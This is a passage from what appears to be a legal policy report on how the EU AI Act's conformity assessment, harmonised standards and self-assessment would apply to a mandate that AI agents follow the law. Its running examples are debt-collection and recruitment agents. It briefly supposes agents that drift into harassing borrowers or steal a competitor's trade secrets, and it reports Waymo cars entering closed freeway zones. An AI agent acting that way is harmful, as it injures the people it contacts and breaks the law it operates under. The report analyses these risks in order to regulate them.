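The 2026 amendments also changed who organises outside review for some of the largest AI companies. The Commission's AI Office is generally the sole supervisor when one company or group develops both the model and the system built on it. Exceptions include systems in regulated products and those of police forces. When the AI Office is the sole supervisor, the Commission is responsible for any third-party assessment the system needs before reaching the market. It must pass the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and is paid by the provider. A company such as Google that wanted outside review of a face-recognition agent built on its own model would apparently apply to the Commission rather than choosing a notified body itself.

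### Five agents and their routes

| Agent | Classification | Route | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects overdue consumer loans | Outside Annex III, as long as it does not evaluate creditworthiness | No conformity assessment | Not applicable |
| Ranks job applicants | Annex III, point 4 | Self-assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Searches recorded camera footage for a suspect's face, for the police | Annex III, point 1 | Review by the market surveillance authority, or self-assessment if the provider has applied the standards or common specifications and prefers it | 2 December 2027 |
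| Adjusts the dose on a patient's insulin pump | Medical device law in Annex I | Medical device procedure, extended to the AI Act's requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Handles any office task, with no high-risk uses excluded | Annex III, on the Commission's draft reading | Self-assessment, unless its uses include biometrics | 2 December 2027 |

The debt-collection agent could come to need a conformity assessment more easily than the table suggests. It proposes repayment plans, and to improve them, its provider might have it estimate what each borrower can afford. If the lender used that estimate to decide whether to grant a new loan, the agent would be evaluating creditworthiness under point 5, and the provider would have to carry out the assessment itself.

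Some of the Act applies even without that feature. Since August 2026 the provider has had to design the agent so that borrowers know they are dealing with an AI. The Act also prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, including those that come from their economic situation, which matters for software that pressures people in debt. The European Commission considers these prohibitions particularly relevant to agents and notes that complying with them may require safeguards in the agent's design. But nobody has to check that the agent complies before it starts calling borrowers.

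### Obeying the law is not on the list

Under every route in Article 43, the system is assessed against the same requirements, in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The recitals to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describe the risks these requirements address as bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. No article requires the system to obey the law in general.

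Some unlawful conduct falls within the requirements anyway. A provider that trains its system on data must examine the data for biases likely to cause discrimination that EU law prohibits, and its risk management must cover foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. An assessment of the recruitment agent should therefore detect a tendency to reject older applicants. Assessors have no comparable reason to check whether the agent would copy a competitor's confidential list of candidates. That would be theft of a trade secret, but the agent could do it while meeting the requirements for accuracy, logging and cybersecurity.

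Passing the assessment also does not make a system's use lawful. The European Commission similarly cautions in its draft guidelines that including a system among the examples does not mean its use is lawful, since other legislation still applies.

The closest thing in the Act to a legality mandate is a prohibition that has applied since 2 December 2026. Providers may not market a system built to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. They also may not market a general system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this. Providers must therefore design systems not to carry out one kind of unlawful order, and advocates of law-following AI want a similar duty for a much wider range of laws. But the Act requires no conformity assessment for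 this prohibition. Providers judge their own safeguards, and authorities intervene if the safeguards turn out to be inadequate.

If "follows the law" were added to the Act's existing requirements and nothing else changed, the Act's current assessment routes would apply to it. The provider of the recruitment agent would certify its own agent's lawfulness, and the debt-collection agent would not be covered at all, although it can break the law in every message it sends. The Commission could use delegated acts to add debt collection to Annex III, if it judged the risk comparable to that of the uses already there, and then to move that use to outside review. Adding the legality requirement itself would require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

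A legality mandate should probably have its own routing rule. The AI Act sorts systems by field, which makes some sense for the risks it was written for, since a biased system does more damage in hiring than in recommending films. Sorting by field suits legality less well, because an agent with access to email and a bank account can commit fraud in any field, and Annex III takes no account of what tools an agent can use.

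### Agents whose behaviour drifts

An assessment covers only one version of a system, so Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is roughly a change that the provider did not plan and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system that keeps learning after release may change without a new assessment, but only in ways that the provider determined beforehand and described in the technical documentation.

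This rule is hard to apply to agents because their behaviour can change without anyone editing the software. An agent that keeps notes on earlier tasks might record that borrowers pay sooner when it calls during dinner, and begin to call only then. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift. It is difficult to say when such drift stops being adaptation that the provider anticipated and becomes a substantial modification.

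Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. This seems right, because a provider that cannot trace how its agent has changed cannot show that the agent in use is still the one it assessed, or tell when a new assessment is due. Hiring a notified body would not solve the problem, since it would lack the same records.

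However, this conclusion covers only drift that the provider cannot follow through logs and repeated testing. It rests on legal analysis of the Act and of standards that were still in draft in January 2026, not on tests of agents, so it does not show how many agents drift untraceably. It also applies only to high-risk systems. Because the debt-collection agent never needed an assessment under Article 43, it could drift from polite reminders to harassment without triggering a new one.

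One practical response, described by the law firm Bristows in *Spotlight on agentic AI*, is a documented procedure for deciding when a detected change meets the Act's test. Nannini and colleagues propose that providers start earlier, with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the debt-collection agent, this would include the loan accounts, the telephone line, the borrowers and anyone else who might answer the phone. Such an inventory would be just as useful under a legality mandate, because an assessor has to know what an agent can do before working out which laws it could break.

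### The new dates

No provider has to follow any of these routes yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities.

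The Commission wanted the rules to start after a decision confirming that the standards were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The rules will therefore start on time even if the standards are late, unless lawmakers postpone the rules again. If a provider of a biometric system then has neither standards nor common specifications to apply, it must go to a notified body.

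Many agents released before these dates will avoid assessment for longer. The rules cover an older system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A provider that lawfully put one unit on the market in time can keep selling units of the same type and model. This exemption suits a medical scanner better than an agent, because a provider that replaces an agent's underlying model every few months would struggle to argue that the design has stayed the same. Neither the Act nor the amendments settle this point. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. A police force that begins using a face-recognition agent in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the requirements apply, as long as its design does not change significantly.

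The amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance in a product no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that controls a lift's brakes would be a safety component, but one that schedules the lift's maintenance visits probably would not.

When applying for designation, a notified body must now use a list of codes to identify the kinds of AI it is competent to assess, and the list includes "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies. Lawmakers evidently expect notified bodies to review some agents, which under the current Article 43 will be biometric agents and agents in regulated products.

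### Changes still to come

The Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft when consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter *Draft high-risk guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026). Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The passage on broad marketing matters most to a provider of a general-purpose agent, because a change there could take the agent out of the high-risk category or confirm that it belongs there.

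EU institutions are also reconsidering the New Legislative Framework, the general product rules on which the AI Act builds. The framework contains the common definitions and procedures for conformity assessment and CE marking. The Commission has consulted on revising it, and RREUSE, a network of reuse and repair enterprises, was among those that replied. In *Towards the EU Product Act*, the consumer organisation BEUC calls the coming law the European Product Act and wants it to strengthen market surveillance. In October 2026 the Commission separately proposed changes to the standardisation system to speed it up and give smaller companies more influence, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

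A legality mandate that adopts the EU's procedures by cross-reference would change whenever the EU rules changed. A drafter who wants a stable route should copy the chosen procedure into the mandate.

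## Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure, and its other requirements are about as general. Harmonised standards supply the more definite criteria that assessors need, and a provider that follows one gains a legal advantage, the presumption of conformity. If a legality mandate copied this arrangement, a technical committee could end up defining what it means for an agent to follow the law.

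### From request to presumption

The process begins with a standardisation request, in which the European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard and lists the legal provisions it should support. The Commission made its first request for AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The amended version, M/613, refers to the Act's final text. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations, accepted the work and gave it to a joint committee, JTC 21.

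*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how the committee writes a standard. Drafters use a fixed vocabulary, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. They label each clause as informative or normative, and anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with the normative clauses. An annex matches the clauses to articles of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.

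The draft then goes to the participating countries for a public enquiry, in which they can vote and comment. For prEN 18286, a draft standard on quality management systems, the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that can also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer body ANEC. After the enquiry, the committee revises the text and the national bodies hold a formal vote. The vote on prEN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

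A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The process took almost three and a half years from the first request.

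### One standard finished, six to come

EN 18286 is the first standard in support of the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It appears to be the only one the Commission has cited so far. JTC 21 is working on six other main standards. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 all six were still working drafts that had not reached public enquiry.

| Standard | Subject | AI Act provisions | Latest known status |
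|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Article 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Article 10(2), points (f) and (g) | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 | Working draft, early 2026 |
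| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Working draft, early 2026 |

The original deadline for the standards was April 2025, and the Commission later moved it to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If one of these drafts passes its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without the later formal vote. These measures save months, but fewer people write the text and the countries vote on it only once.

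None of the drafts uses "agent" as a category, though some of their content applies to agents. The risk management draft, for example, requires the provider to consider how autonomous the system is and how much it adapts in operation. But Nannini and colleagues point out that the most detailed research on attacks against agents appeared too late for the cybersecurity draft. They also cite The Future Society, a think tank, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

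EN 18286, the finished standard, mostly covers the provider's organisation. A company that follows it to build a recruitment agent can claim the presumption for its management procedures and for drawing up its technical documentation, but not for the agent's accuracy or fairness. The original wording of Article 40, which creates the presumption, refers only to the requirements for the system itself, so it seems not to cover management procedures. A 2026 amendment also mentions a presumption for the provider's obligations, so lawmakers apparently accept that EN 18286 can support one.

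### What the presumption does

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Without a standard, a provider has to defend its own methods in detail, and an assessor has to judge whether they are good enough. If the provider has followed a cited standard, the assessor or authority presumes that the system conforms on the points the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees needs evidence. Bisconti and Galisai stress that the provider must still comply with the law itself.

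Providers may use methods other than harmonised standards, but they then have more to prove. CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft *prEN 18286* (2025) requires a provider that relies on other standards or its own technical solution to document each essential requirement that harmonised standards do not cover, and to justify its measures with objective evidence. This extra work is also the practical reason most manufacturers of ordinary products follow harmonised standards.

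The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The annex to the enquiry draft lists the matching clauses for each part of Article 17. The entry for Article 17(2), which adjusts the provider's duties to its size, reads "Not covered". The entry for risk management adds a condition that the provider's risk management system must comply with Article 9. The annex also states that the presumption lasts only while the standard remains cited in the Official Journal, and that other EU laws may apply to the same product.

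Evidence can rebut the presumption. A market surveillance authority can test a system that follows every clause of a standard and find that it still breaches the Act. The authority must then state whether shortcomings in the standard helped cause the breach. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw its citation. A toymaker whose train passes the cylinder test starts a dispute in a good position, but it would still lose if the authority showed that the train endangers children in a way the test misses.

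Lawmakers can also extend a presumption of conformity from one law to another. Under the amendments of July 2026, a machine that follows the AI Act's standards gets this presumption under the machinery rules until specific standards for AI in machinery are ready. Lawmakers could likewise use existing standards, such as those for logging, in a legality mandate instead of waiting years for new ones.

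### When the Commission writes the rules itself

Article 41 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 41* page reproduces, lets the Commission adopt common specifications only as a fallback. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of the following must have happened:

- The standards bodies refused the request.
- They missed the deadline.
- They delivered a standard that deals inadequately with fundamental rights.
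- They delivered a standard that does not match the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must not already cite a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. The AI standards missed their first deadline, but under this condition the Commission could not replace them as long as it expected them reasonably soon.

A provider that follows common specifications gets the same kind of presumption as one that follows a harmonised standard. But a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which makes common specifications closer to binding rules than harmonised standards are. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

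Common specifications would suit a legality mandate better than harmonised standards in two respects. A committee of member states votes on them, so governments share responsibility for the text. The Commission could also correct them faster after a court ruling, since it would not have to wait for JTC 21.

### The Code of Practice gives no presumption

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the source of the "lawlessness" definition, may rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act until a harmonised standard exists for their obligations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity" and that regulators will assume signatories comply. But in the same month, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) advised that following the Code gives no such presumption.

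DLA Piper was right about the law. In the amending regulation of July 2026, the European Union says that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Lawmakers therefore removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

CSET was right that developers have strong reasons to sign the Code. The Commission says it will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting fines. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission still judges each case on its facts. A developer that follows the Code and examines its model for lawlessness has evidence that it assessed a risk, but neither it nor a company that builds an agent on that model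 has a presumption that the model obeys the law.

### The argument against a standard for legality

Suppose a legislature enacted the requirement for debt-collection agents, with its contact-point rule and its ban on harassment, coercion and undue influence, and then asked JTC 21 for a harmonised standard. Critics could object as follows:

1. Standards bodies may specify methods for meeting a legal requirement, but they may not decide what the law demands.
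2. Whether an agent has acted lawfully depends on what courts decide.
3. A standard for lawful conduct would have to describe that conduct before any court had ruled on it.
4. Once the Commission cited the standard, the law would presume that an agent matching the description conformed.
5. Private drafters would therefore settle legal questions that belong to legislatures and courts.

Methods and law are distinct in principle but often hard to separate in practice. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argued that under the Commission's original proposal the real rule-making would take place in standardisation, and doubted that the standards bodies had the expertise in fundamental rights to do it. Even the width of the cylinder used to test toys is a policy choice, since it determines which toys a company may sell. But parents, toymakers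 and doctors agree that a child should not choke, while lenders and borrowers disagree about how much pressure a debt collector may apply. A committee that set a numerical limit on that pressure would be choosing between them.

The drafting process only partly makes up for this. The European Ombudsman asked the European Commission how transparent and inclusive the drafting of AI standards is, and how the Commission reviews the result. The Commission replied that the procedure includes its own review before a standard is cited. JTC 21 has set up a task group on inclusiveness. But consumer groups and trade unions can comment but not vote, and lenders and AI companies would have an obvious interest in sending experts.

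The claim that legality depends on courts holds for open-ended legal standards such as undue influence, but hardly for bright-line rules such as the contact-point duty. A court might find that eleven polite reminders in a fortnight unduly influenced a pensioner but not a property developer.

### What two court cases change

The Court of Justice of the European Union has twice considered what kind of text a harmonised standard is. In the earlier case, *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a building in Dublin, and the floors cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued for breach of contract. A harmonised standard covered the stone's sulphur content, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how far the standard mattered.

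The Court held that it could interpret the standard because harmonised standards are part of EU law. However, according to EU Law Radar, national law alone determines whether such a standard supplies an implied term in a private contract. RENFORCE Blog (2017), a legal blog at Utrecht University, notes that the Court derived the standard's legal effects from its publication in the Official Journal. The committee's text therefore gets its legal force from an act of a public institution.

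This weakens the critics' conclusion in two ways. The Court can interpret the standards, so the drafters do not have final authority over what they mean. And a presumption that an agent meets a product requirement need not prevent a national court from finding that the lender harassed a particular borrower. The mandate should state this limit on the presumption expressly, as the sample requirement does by preserving every legal claim.

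In the other case, Public.Resource.Org (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because CEN held the copyright, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the organisations. Verfassungsblog (2024) explains that the Court again described harmonised standards as part of EU law because of their legal effects, and found a public interest in access to them. A borrower should therefore be able to read a standard for debt-collection agents without buying it.

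Lawyers still disagree about how broadly to read "part of EU law". The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that in James Elliott the phrase concerned only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That reading became harder to defend after Public.Resource.Org, because the Court used the same description in an appeal about access to documents. If the broader reading is correct, it partly supports the critics, since it means private committees draft texts that become law.

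Court review is also slow. The Irish question reached the Court at the end of December 2014, and the answer came 22 months later. In that time, the debt-collection agent would make 4.4 million contacts, and its provider would benefit from the presumption throughout. Relying on courts to correct a standard therefore works well for rare disputes, like the Irish one about crushed stone, but much less well for software that repeats the same error every few seconds.

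### What a standard can fix without defining the law

A standard can be useful without defining lawful conduct. It can specify the provider's procedures, when the agent must stop and ask a human, and how to test the agent. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar division for AI in general. Broad standards would set out processes and the form of the evidence, while separate documents for each sector would set thresholds, such as an acceptable error rate in medical diagnosis.

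The enquiry draft of EN 18286 already requires the provider to determine which regulatory requirements apply to its systems and to review them systematically. These include at least the AI Act, and the definition leaves room for other laws. The provider must assign people to monitor each requirement and take complaints into account. These clauses don't specify what debt collection law, or any other law outside the AI Act, requires.

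Bisconti and Galisai also suggest several methods that would work well for testing whether an agent follows the law. They would check that the measured result, such as a breach rate, stays stable when testers vary the conditions. They would not expect identical outputs from a repeated test, because the same agent can respond differently to the same borrower. Testers would report confidence intervals, and people outside the development team would try to provoke failures. Logs would record every external action the agent took.

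However, test methods are less neutral than they look. The sample requirement tolerates one missing contact point in 10,000 contacts, and the committee would have to turn that limit into a test. Two options illustrate the problem:

| Test | Chance that an agent exactly at the legal limit passes | Chance that an agent with twice the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| No breach in 30,000 contacts | 5% | 0.2% |
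| At most three breaches in 30,000 contacts | 65% | 15% |

The stricter test protects borrowers, but it fails nearly every agent that only just complies with the law. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent could omit the contact point only about once in 585,000 contacts. The more lenient test is fairer to providers, but it passes roughly one in seven agents that break the rule twice as often as the law allows. The choice of test determines whether borrowers or providers bear the risk of error, so the legislature should make it. It could specify, for example, that no more than 5% of agents that break the rule at twice the permitted rate may pass.

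A procedural standard is also limited because a provider could keep a perfect register of legal duties and still sell an agent that bullies people. Following the standard's procedural clauses should therefore create a presumption of conformity only with procedural duties, and the mandate must contain such duties for the presumption to apply. The sample requirement contains hardly any. A drafter who wants providers to benefit from following such a standard would have to add them, as the AI Act does in Article 17.

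### A standard for the debt-collection agent

The following sketch assumes that the legislature has added duties to monitor the law and keep records, and has fixed the confidence level for tests. The regulator is the authority that supervises debt collection.

| Clause | What the provider does | Could it support a presumption? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register of duties | Lists each duty in the mandate with its legal source, assigns someone to monitor it and updates the list when the law changes | Yes, for the duty to monitor the law |
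| 2. Contact point | Searches every message and call transcript for the lender's contact point and runs the test before deployment | Yes, for the contact-point rule |
| 3. Handover | Makes the agent pass the case to a named employee in situations the regulator has listed, such as a disputed debt or a serious illness | Yes, for the listed situations only |
| 4. Records | Logs every contact, the lender's instructions, the model version and every external action | Yes, for the duty to keep records |
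| 5. Review of contact histories | Picks 600 borrowers at random, gives each history to three reviewers who work separately under the regulator's guidance, and reports their disagreements | Only for the way the provider carried out the review |
| 6. Contact frequency | Alerts the lender when the agent contacts someone unusually often | No, the clause is informative |
| 7. Harassment, coercion and undue influence | Applies the mandate and court decisions, since the standard contains no definition | No |

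The contact-point clause is the strongest candidate because software can check it and the law has set the limit, but it still leaves a question of interpretation. A phone number that nobody answers would pass the software check, and the presumption would help the provider until someone called the number. An authority could then reasonably find that it is not a contact point where the borrower can get information.

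The handover clause is testable if the regulator supplies the list. Testers could run 200 scripted conversations in which the agent should stop. If it stopped every time, they could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1.5% of such cases, provided the scripts resemble real conversations. The presumption would not cover doubtful situations outside the list, so the provider would need other evidence that the agent recognises them.

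Clause 5 needs the most careful wording. It can specify how to sample borrowers and keep reviewers independent, but the regulator must write the guidance on what counts as harassment. If the standard contained that guidance, the committee would be defining the law. Separate guidance is also faster to update when a court rules that a practice is harassment, because the regulator can revise a few paragraphs within weeks, whereas EN 18286 took years.

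The frequency clause is informative for a similar reason. If the drafters made a numerical limit normative and matched it to the ban on harassment, an agent that kept to the limit would be presumed to comply with the ban however it treated borrowers. The annex to the standard should therefore list harassment, coercion and undue influence and mark each "Not covered". If the committee matched the limit to the ban anyway, the Commission could cite the standard with a restriction excluding that clause.

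Suppose a borrower complains that the agent sent him forty polite reminders in a month, and that several lacked a contact point. The provider shows that it followed the whole standard. The authority must then start by presuming that the provider met the contact-point requirement. Forty omissions across all borrowers in one month, twice the number the tolerated rate predicts, would be good evidence against that presumption. No presumption covers harassment. The provider can present the reviewers' findings as evidence, but the authority will read the forty reminders and decide for itself.

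## Self-assessment by the provider

The provider of a debt-collection agent will almost certainly test it first, whichever route the law prescribes. Under self-assessment, the provider also decides whether the results are good enough, and no outsider has to see them before the agent starts contacting borrowers. The AI Act uses this route for most of the uses in Annex III. Two older regimes, for trading algorithms and driverless cars, rely on companies to vouch that machines act lawfully.

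### The procedure in six steps

The EU AI Act's *Annex VI* contains the three checks that make up internal control, and Articles 47 to 49 add a declaration, a marking and a registration. A company that sells an agent for ranking job applicants would go through them in this order:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, which requires written procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting, among other things. This step examines the company more than the agent.
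2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the agent meets the Act's essential requirements. For this agent, the file should show how accurate the rankings are and whether they put older applicants at a disadvantage.
3. It verifies that its design process and its monitoring after release match the technical documentation. If the file promises monthly checks on rejected applicants, the provider needs the staff and data to carry them out.
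4. It signs the declaration of conformity. The European Commission's *Article 47* page adds that the provider must keep the declaration available to national authorities for ten years and is responsible for keeping it accurate and up to date.
5. It affixes the CE marking. Software has no casing to print on, so the marking can be digital if users can easily find it in the interface.
6. It registers itself and the agent in the EU database. The public can read the entry for a recruitment agent, but entries for police and migration systems go into a section that only authorities can see.

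Annex VI does not require the people who check the agent to be different from the people who built it, and it does not require a separate assessment report. In the second and third steps, the provider works from a file that it wrote itself. Testing comes earlier, under Article 9, which requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. If the file omits a failed test, the provider could complete all six steps without coming across it.

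Annex V of the EU AI Act requires the declaration to state that the provider issues it on its sole responsibility. If the system processes personal data, as a recruitment agent does, the provider must also declare that it complies with EU data protection law. Annex VI has no step for checking that claim, since its three checks cover only the AI Act's own requirements. Similarly, if a drafter added "follows the law" to the declaration without adding a matching check, the provider would have to sign the claim, but nobody would have to verify it.

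### Who can inspect the file, and what a false declaration risks

Market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's technical documentation and its training and testing data. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and the documents and tests have not been enough. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain the documentation they need for their work. A rejected applicant can read only the public entry in the database.

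The AI Act has no separate offence of signing a false declaration, but a provider that signs one has breached its duties under Article 16. The text adopted in 2024 sets a maximum fine for this of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower figure is the limit. Giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. When setting a fine, an authority considers whether the provider acted deliberately or carelessly.

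These powers matter only if someone reads the file. The procedure does not require anyone to send it to an authority, so a careless provider may reasonably expect that nobody will read it until somebody complains.

### A trial run with an emotion recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald described how they assessed their own facial emotion recognition system, a rebuilt version of the software behind the art installation RIOT. The installation films its viewers and changes the plot of a film according to whether they look angry, afraid, calm or surprised. They used a questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. They assessed only reliability and fairness, and left out other dimensions of similar risk because they lacked time.

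The first version classified 54% of the test images correctly, which seemed tolerable, but further testing showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% of an even guess among four emotions. The images also had no labels for age, sex or race, so nobody could check whether the system worked equally well for everyone. The researchers added images, labelled them, redesigned the model and tested it again. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%, and the researchers concluded that the system met the criteria for both dimensions.

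The exercise improved the system and uncovered a problem that the existing documentation had not revealed. But it also shows that an honest assessor can judge its own results generously. Accuracy for people over 70 was 46%, more than 22 percentage points below that of the other age groups. The researchers could not find more images of old people and noted that they were not the installation's main audience, so they recorded this as a known limitation and passed the system on fairness. They also counted the higher confidence as an improvement in reliability. The new system's confidence was 79% and its accuracy was 68%, so if both figures are averages over the same images, it was overconfident. An outside assessor might have objected to either decision. The researchers published all these numbers and had no product to sell, whereas a company would have more reason to be generous.

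Autischer and colleagues state that they did not carry out the AI Act's procedure. The Fraunhofer questionnaire is not a harmonised standard, and none existed for the Act at the time. They would also have needed a quality management system, a plan for monitoring after release and a formal declaration. The Act would also have required a notified body, because emotion recognition is a biometric use and they had not applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

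### Trading algorithms

Investment firms in the EU have had to assess their own trading algorithms since 2018. These programs decide when to buy or sell and send the orders themselves, so they are an early example of software that can break the law at high speed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to test an algorithm before deploying it or substantially updating it. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the rules of the exchanges it trades on and does not contribute to disorderly trading. A person chosen by senior management then authorises the algorithm's release, within limits the firm has set on the number and value of its orders.

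Each year the firm repeats the exercise for all its algorithms. Its risk management staff write a validation report, internal auditors (if the firm has them) audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must remedy any deficiency they find. It must also stress-test its systems at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months.

The regulation handles market manipulation differently. Manipulation is an open-ended legal standard. A trader who places large orders and cancels them seconds later may have changed their mind, or may have wanted to mislead others about demand. The regulation requires the firm to run automated surveillance over every order and produce alerts by the next trading day, rather than certify before release that its algorithm will never manipulate a market. Staff pass suspicious cases to the compliance department, which reports them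 to the exchange or the authorities where appropriate.

This division would suit the debt-collection agent. Its provider can test for missing contact points before release, as a trading firm tests for compliance with an exchange's rules. It can also test for harassment then, but continuous review of real conversations would probably find more.

The trading rules also require more internal independence than Annex VI. The people who monitor trading for the risk department must not report to the trader whose algorithm they watch, and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge traders, though all of them still work for the firm. The firm that uses the algorithm remains fully responsible even if it bought the software. In the AI Act's terms, the deployer does the annual self-assessment. If debt collection worked the same way, each lender would review the agent as it runs under that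 lender's own instructions, which the provider may never have seen.

### Driverless cars in California

California asks carmakers for something much closer to a certificate of legality. A manufacturer needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can deploy driverless cars, so the system as a whole is not self-assessment. But the department takes the manufacturer's word on several points. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer of an ordinary car to certify that it has tested its cars for at least 50,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads, and that it has designed them so that they cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain, the roads and conditions they are meant for.

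Another certificate concerns traffic law. In the wording California adopted in 2018, the manufacturer certifies that it has designed the technology to detect and respond to road situations in compliance with the state's Vehicle Code and local driving rules, except where breaking a rule makes the car's occupants or other road users safer. For example, the car might cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist.

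A drafter could borrow much of this certificate. It names the body of law, limits it to the rules of driving and ties it to the conditions of use. However, it describes how the manufacturer designed the car, not how often the car breaks the law. A car that runs a red light does not prove the certificate false, since the manufacturer may have designed it to stop. The required mileage also reveals little about how often violations occur. If the cars committed none in 50,000 miles, the manufacturer could be 95% confident only that they commit fewer than one per 16,700 miles or so.

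California therefore depends heavily on correcting problems later, and in April 2026 it strengthened its powers to do so. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, and how many it runs. Police can also cite the company for its cars' traffic violations, as Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

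The department used its power against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, seven months later. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the department called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all California freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The cars continued to drive on the state's city streets. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway driving in other states too.

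The order came within a week and affected only the roads where the problem occurred. But similar incidents had already happened on 18 May. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The first remedy had therefore failed, and it took more than five months to find out. As reported, the order was based on danger to the public, not on a finding that any of Waymo's certificates was false.

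Correction after the fact also depended on people noticing the problem. Construction workers and patrol officers were on the freeway, and a passing driver filmed one of the cars. Harassment by a debt-collection agent is harder to notice because it happens in private, and a borrower who receives the agent's messages cannot tell whether thousands of others receive them too.

### What makes the provider a good assessor

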